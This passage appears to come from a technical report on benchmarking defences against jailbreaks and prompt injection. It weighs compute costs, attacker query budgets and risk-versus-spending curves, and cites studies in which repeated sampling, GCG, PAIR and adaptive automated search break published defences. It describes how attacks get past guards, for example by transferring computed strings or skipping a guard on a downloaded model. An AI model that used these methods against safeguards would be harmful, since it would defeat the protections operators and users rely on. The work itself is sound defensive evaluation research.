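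A more practical argument is that organisers have to pay to evaluate the slow entries too. For MetaPI, Wang and colleagues spent about $65 on collecting the normal runs, choosing goals and writing the attacks, or $0.32 to $0.39 per attack. Running all the defences cost about $87 more, bringing the total to roughly $152. The total excludes two models that ran on the researchers' own hardware. Writing the attacks took 4.6 to 6.4 hours per benchmark, using parallel processes. Running the defences took about a day per benchmark, mostly because of those that rerun the agent or call a guard at every step.

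These sums are small enough that they hardly justify a separate ranking. At roughly $10 per defence, organisers could test 20 entries ten times each for about $2,000. Time would be a bigger problem, because if the running time grows in proportion, those 200 tests would take about 25 days per benchmark unless the organisers used more machines. If the agent used a model that costs 50 times as much as the one in MetaPI, a single test of one defence would cost about $500. Organisers could then charge developers for computation above an allowance, or test every defence on a smaller set of tasks. Both options would limit the organisers' bill and keep all the defences in one comparison. Testing only the costly defences on fewer tasks would undermine that comparison, because their results would be less precise than those of the cheap defences and would cover different attacks.

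The best argument for a separate track is that it gives developers a reason to work on expensive defences. Model prices may fall, so a method that doubles the bill today could become affordable before it is obsolete. DRIFT's results on Terminal-Bench suggest that careful checking can stop attacks that a repeated prompt does not. If cheap prompts win every general ranking, developers may give up on such designs too early.

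A separate track would encourage work on MELON as much as work on DRIFT, though, whereas the Pareto frontier would favour DRIFT. DRIFT is on the frontier for ASR and token use on VitaBench and Terminal-Bench, because no defence that used fewer tokens had an ASR as low. MELON isn't on it for any of the three benchmarks. The frontier shows developers of compute-heavy defences, and the people who might pay for the extra computation, whether that computation has achieved anything.

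On present evidence, organisers should not create a track for defences that call a large model at every step. They should list the calls beside each result, as the rulebook proposes, and base any tracks on measured compute. A separate track for high-compute defences would make more sense once several defences above the threshold keep enough clean utility to be admitted and stop more attacks than the best low-compute prompt. In MetaPI, DRIFT comes closest, but it reduces the agent's ordinary performance by 13 to 16%.

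## How much computation the attacker should be given

A defence that uses a lot of computation deserves a high rank if it stops more attacks than one that uses little, but it can also rank high because the testers cut the attack short. Testers usually have a fixed amount of computation, so when each query to the defended system uses more of it, they can make fewer attempts and get fewer successes.

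### A defence that does nothing

Suppose an attack on a chatbot succeeds on 5% of attempts, each attempt takes one unit of computation, and the attacker has 100 units. If p is the chance per attempt and K is the number of attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 0.05 and K = 100, the chance of success is 99.4%. If the developers add a defence that only makes every query take four times as much computation, the same 100 units allow 25 attempts, and the chance of success falls to 72.3%. A benchmark that limits the attacker's computation would count this 27-point drop as an improvement in robustness, although each attempt is as likely to fool the chatbot as before.

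The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts are independent. Real attacks often break both assumptions. Many attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances later on. Targets also differ, so some harmful requests get an answer almost at once while others fail hundreds of times. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these differences with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts N, they derive:

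share of targets still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α)

C is a constant, and a small α means that many targets are almost impossible to break. If the chance of breaking a target in one attempt averages 5% across targets and follows a Beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 9.5, the attacker breaks about 71% of targets in 100 attempts and 48% in 25. The empty defence still gets credit for the 23-point difference.

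*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that GPT-3.5 answered 46% of plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, at least once in 5 attempts, 56% in 15, 63% in 36 and 67% in 80. These results show how much targets can vary. If every request had the same chance of success, 46% in 5 attempts would mean about 12% per attempt, and practically every request would succeed within 80. The formula from Feng and colleagues fits much better. A curve of that form through the first and last results gives 56% at 15 attempts and 62% at 36. On the same curve, cutting 80 attempts to 20 would lower the success rate from 67% to about 58%. This bias is smaller than in the simple example, but still large enough to change a ranking.

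The number of attempts can also change which attack looks stronger. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. The same can happen with defences. Suppose one defence leaves 20% of targets open and fully protects the rest, while under another, each attempt has a 5% chance of success on any target. The second defence has a lower ASR for the first four attempts and a higher one from the fifth onwards. After 100 attempts, its ASR is 99.4%, compared with 20% for the first.

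### Why budgets have to match

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for GCG, which computes strings to add to a request. The earlier study generated 392 responses per request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single response for GCG. If each response has even a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three for the other.

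In one study, 83% of plain requests succeeded within 50 attempts on a small Llama 2 model with its output set to be highly random. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had reached 88% on the same model with a similar number of attempts, though with a different judge. Much of the success of seemingly clever attacks may therefore come from repeated attempts.

A defence tested with one attempt per target can benefit in the same way. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an LLM attacker sees the defender's responses and changes its approach. When they scored only the attacker's first turn, the attack success rate was 0% to 1%, which left little room to distinguish a good defence from a poor one.

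### Equal queries

The simplest rule gives the attacker the same number of queries to every defended system. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* applies it within each category of attack and cites Chouldechova and colleagues as the reason. Its budgets for each harmful request are:

| Category of attack | Queries |
|---|---|
| Strings computed on another model | 15 |
| Templates that dictate the style of the answer | 5 |
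| Templates that give the model a persona | 5 |
| Templates that disguise the request | 36 |
| Prompts written by another LLM | 80 |

An attack succeeds if any query within the budget gets a harmful answer. The first category allows 15 queries, so an attack with five variants can try each three times, while an attack with one variant can try it 15 times. Sharing a budget makes attacks within a category comparable, but not attacks in different categories. ReNeLLM, an LLM-written attack, had an average success rate of 76% across six undefended models with 80 queries, while a style template averaged 50% with five. We can't tell from these figures how the template would have done with 80 queries.

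*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* keeps the attacks' budgets fixed when defences are added, however much computation a defence uses. It recommends one combination of defences that has 43.1 billion parameters in total and adds 2.16 seconds per answer, and another that has 7.1 billion and adds no delay. The larger reduced attack success by an average of 97.4% and the smaller by 86.7%. Both faced the same number of queries, so the difference can't be due to a shorter attack. It could still be due to the choice of attacks, because the study selected them on undefended models and did not adapt them to the defences.

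Attackers with the same query budget can use different amounts of computation, because the budget counts only queries to the target. It leaves out the computation used by the LLM that writes the prompts and by the gradient search that produces the computed strings. This omission matters when comparing attacks, but less so when comparing defences, as long as every defence faces the same attacks.

Allowing many queries also magnifies the judge model's mistakes. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as harmful, a perfectly safe system will have an apparent ASR of 63% after 100 attempts. Organisers who allow many attempts should have people check the successes.

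### Equal computation

One rule is to give the attacker the same amount of computation against every defence. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this rule to compare attacks on image classifiers. Each attack can make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. A program around the classifier counts the passes and stops the attack at the limit. An ordinary attack uses one pass of each kind per step, so it can run for 1,000 steps.

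Cinà and colleagues count passes because a limit on steps would be unfair. Some attacks restart several times or search internally for good settings, so one of their steps can take many passes. In a comparison of 102 implementations, small differences in how an attack used its allowance had large effects. For example, one library's version of an attack called APGD restarted five times instead of once and ran out of passes early. Its score for finding small perturbations fell from 90.9% to about 26%.

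Passes are a better unit than time for the attacker's budget. In one test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, APGD made fewer forward passes than another attack but took about three times as long, partly because of how APGD's developers had written the code. Under a time limit, the results would have depended on the quality of the programming as well as the attack.

To use such a cap for defences, organisers have to decide where to count forward passes. If they count at the level of the whole defended system, each request for a label counts as one pass, however many the defence runs internally. If they count at the base classifier, the defence's own passes also use up the attacker's allowance. Shi's test-time defence runs 110 passes per picture, so a limit of 2,000 would then let the attacker test no more than 18 pictures.

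Equal computation can also penalise a good defence. Suppose a guard model uses 0.1 units per query and blocks 90% of attack prompts before the main model runs. The attacker's chance of success per attempt falls from 5% to 0.5%, but the average attempt now takes only 0.2 units because the main model rarely runs. The table compares this guard with the empty defence, again assuming independent attempts.

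| Defence | Overhead ratio on ordinary queries | Attacker's success in 100 attempts | Attacker's success with 100 units | Units needed for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 14 |
| Empty defence | 4.0 | 99.4% | 72.3% | 56 |
| Guard | 1.1 | 39.4% | 91.8% | 28 |

The guard is clearly the best defence when the attacker gets the same number of attempts against each one. When the attacker instead gets the same amount of computation, it can make 500 attempts against the guard but only 25 against the empty defence, so the empty defence ranks first. Equal computation therefore favours defences that waste computation over a guard that needs little to reject an attack.

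### A curve of risk against spending

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose a third rule, which doesn't require organisers to choose a single budget. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article at once and another refuses nine times before complying. After ten attempts, both have an ASR of 100%, although the second took ten times the effort to break. They therefore plot the attacker's success rate against the computation used so far, and read off how much computation the attacker needs to succeed on half the requests.

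The experiments covered ten models, using ten random seeds and 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with up to ten attempts per request. The attacks were GCG; JailBroken, which puts each request into a ready-made template; and PAIR, which has a second LLM rewrite the request after each refusal. The cost is the number of floating-point operations used by the target, the attacker's own model and the judge.

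Each cell below gives the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), and the success rate after ten attempts.

| Model | JailBroken | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 8.2 / 99% | 15.5 / 99% | 20.0 / 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 22.8 / 94% | 38.9 / 97% | 399.7 / 73% |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | 52.4 / 50% | Not reached / 42% | Not reached / 31% |
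| Tulu 3, final version | 25.7 / 90% | 72.4 / 79% | 503.6 / 54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 / 86% | 31.3 / 98% | Not reached / 36% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 24.5 / 83% | 44.8 / 75% | 189.0 / 67% |

GCG needed 20 times as much computation to break the larger Qwen2.5 model as the smaller one, but JailBroken needed only 2.8 times as much. Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to PAIR but less resistant to GCG. Under PAIR, the version without the extra training resisted better at low budgets and worse at high ones, so a benchmark with a single budget could have ranked either version first.

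The compute figures need careful interpretation. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smallest model needs about 0.3 TFLOPs to write a 320-token answer. Most of the 8.2 TFLOPs in the first row must therefore come from the judge, which has 8 billion parameters. Since every model had the same judge, including it in the totals makes the targets' compute requirements look more alike than they are. The published numbers are also not entirely consistent. The study gives the judge's average input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would take about 30 TFLOPs per verdict, more than most of the JailBroken totals.

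*Risk Under Pressure* also ran GCG only briefly, for at most ten steps with 128 candidates each. GCG normally takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), so this was at most about half a percent of a normal run. "Not reached" therefore means only that GCG failed within a very short run. The curves are useful for showing how success grows, but they shouldn't be extrapolated far beyond the last point.

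Ehghaghi and colleagues compared models rather than added defences, and they did not use adaptive attacks. If organisers apply their method to defences, putting computation on the horizontal axis causes the same problem as in the table above, where the attack takes 56 units against the empty defence and 28 against the guard. If the attacker is instead charged the full ordinary amount for every query, blocked or not, reaching 50% against the guard takes 139 attempts and about 153 units. The curve then ranks the defences sensibly, so its horizontal axis should show what the attacker is charged. Organisers should leave out the judge's computation unless the attacker needs a judge too.

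### Attackers without a limit

Nasr and colleagues reject any limit on the attacker's computation because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They assume an attacker who knows the defence's design and has plenty of computing power. They attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to succeed against each. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of them, although most of the developers had reported rates close to zero.

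Spotlighting and Sandwiching, the two low-computation prompt defences from the previous section, were among them. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search raised the figure above 95% for both. In MetaPI, where the attacker had 12 rounds to revise its text, attacks succeeded against them between 20% and 38% of the time. The tasks and models differ, but the gap suggests that MetaPI's figures may understate what an attacker could achieve.

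It is unclear from these results how much of the increase came from computation, because the stronger attacks not only used more of it but also adapted to each defence, which the ready-made ones did not. More than 500 people took part in a contest that Nasr and colleagues organised, and they succeeded in every scenario, while the ready-made attack succeeded in none. A budget measured in floating-point operations would not count these attackers' time and ingenuity.

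An attack with unlimited computation is the right test for a developer's claim that a defence is secure. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing a lot of computation, as encryption does, but only if they need more than today's technology can provide. They don't count a defence as secure if a group of GPUs can break it in 24 hours. By that standard, a defence that only quadruples the computation an attack needs provides no security.

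Attack success rates are a poor basis for ranking defences when almost all of them are above 90%, because the order then depends on small differences. Nasr and colleagues also say that their figures aren't necessarily comparable between defences. Organisers can still separate such defences by how much effort each took to break, as the SaTML contest did by counting the teams that broke each chatbot.

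### Who pays for the defence

Whether a defence's cost protects anybody depends on who pays it. An attacker on a paid service pays for each query, and the company may include the cost of its defence in the price. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 5% of the time, a success costs 20 cents on average. The empty defence quadruples the price, which raises this to 80 cents. That would stop a fraud that earns 50 cents per success, but not a thief who expects $1,000. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that making attacks expensive, like making them fail, could protect a system, and they may be right about low-value attacks. But honest customers also pay four times as much.

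On a free chatbot, the operator pays for every query, including the attacker's. A defence's extra computation therefore limits the attacker only if it forces the operator to ration queries or makes each answer slow, and an attacker with several accounts can send queries in parallel. A limit on the number of queries is more realistic than a limit on computation. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* justifies its equal budgets partly by the risk that repeated suspicious queries will expose the attacker, and that risk doesn't depend on how much computation each query takes.

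With indirect prompt injection, the attacker pays even less. They write a malicious web page once, and the operator of each agent that reads it pays to run the defence. If a defence doubles the agent's token use, the attacker's costs stay the same. A benchmark that gives the attacker fewer attempts because the agent has become expensive to run is imposing a limit set by its own budget, which real attackers don't face.

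The attacker may still need computation to prepare the attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing language models, records the resources used to find an attack prompt separately from those used to generate harmful answers with it. An attacker who needs a copy of the defended agent to practise on must run its defence during the search, but can then use the result against many victims. Some attackers can avoid running the defence by practising on a system that needs less computation. In *Risk Under Pressure*, strings computed on a model with half a billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to a different model with 8 billion. An attacker who runs a downloaded model can also leave out a separate guard, which then neither adds computation nor provides protection.

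A defence may also increase the attacker's total computation by less than its overhead ratio. Suppose each attempt uses one unit of computation for the attacker's own LLM and one for the target. If a defence quadruples the target's share, each attempt uses five units instead of two, or 2.5 times as much. A budget of 200 units then allows 40 attempts instead of 100, and the chance of success falls to 87%. It would fall to 72% if the computation for the whole attempt quadrupled.

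### An attack rule for each kind of track

The specimen rulebook gives adaptive attackers the same budget against every defence. In most tracks, organisers should count that budget in attempts. An attempt should mean one query, or one complete run of an agent, against the whole defended system, however many models the defence runs internally. Attackers should also have the same chance to study each defence beforehand.

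| Kind of track | Attack rule |
|---|---|
| Static image classifiers only | A standard attack such as AutoAttack, or a cap on passes through the classifier, with no time limit |
| One budget cap for every defence | The same number of attempts per target, even for defences that use the whole cap |
| Separate tracks by cost | The same number of attempts in every track |
| One table with costs | ASR after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, with a curve of risk against money if attackers pay for their queries |
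| Agents that read outside text | The same number of rounds to revise the planted text, with the defence's computation left out of the attacker's budget |

Tracks separated by cost need this rule most, because with equal computation the defences in the heavy track would face the fewest attempts.

The organisers have to pay for the difference. For the invented email assistant, 100 attempts at each of 200 attacks, at 10,000 tokens per attempt and $1 per million tokens, would cost $200 without a defence. The same test would cost $800 for defence B and $2,000 for a defence at the heavy track's limit of ten times the base cost. Stopping after the first success on each target would reduce the cost. If it is still too high, the organisers should reduce the number of attempts for every defence, including the cheap ones.

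Benchmark organisers can estimate how well an attack would do with a larger budget without running it at that budget. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per target to predict success rates after 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it suits attacks that repeat or randomly vary a prompt, but it can't predict the success of an attacker who learns from each failure.

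Organisers can also invite unlimited attacks after the official test, but should keep those results in a separate column. The leading entries will probably attract the most attackers, so if the rankings combined both sets of results, a defence that nobody has tried to break could overtake a better one that hundreds of people have attacked.
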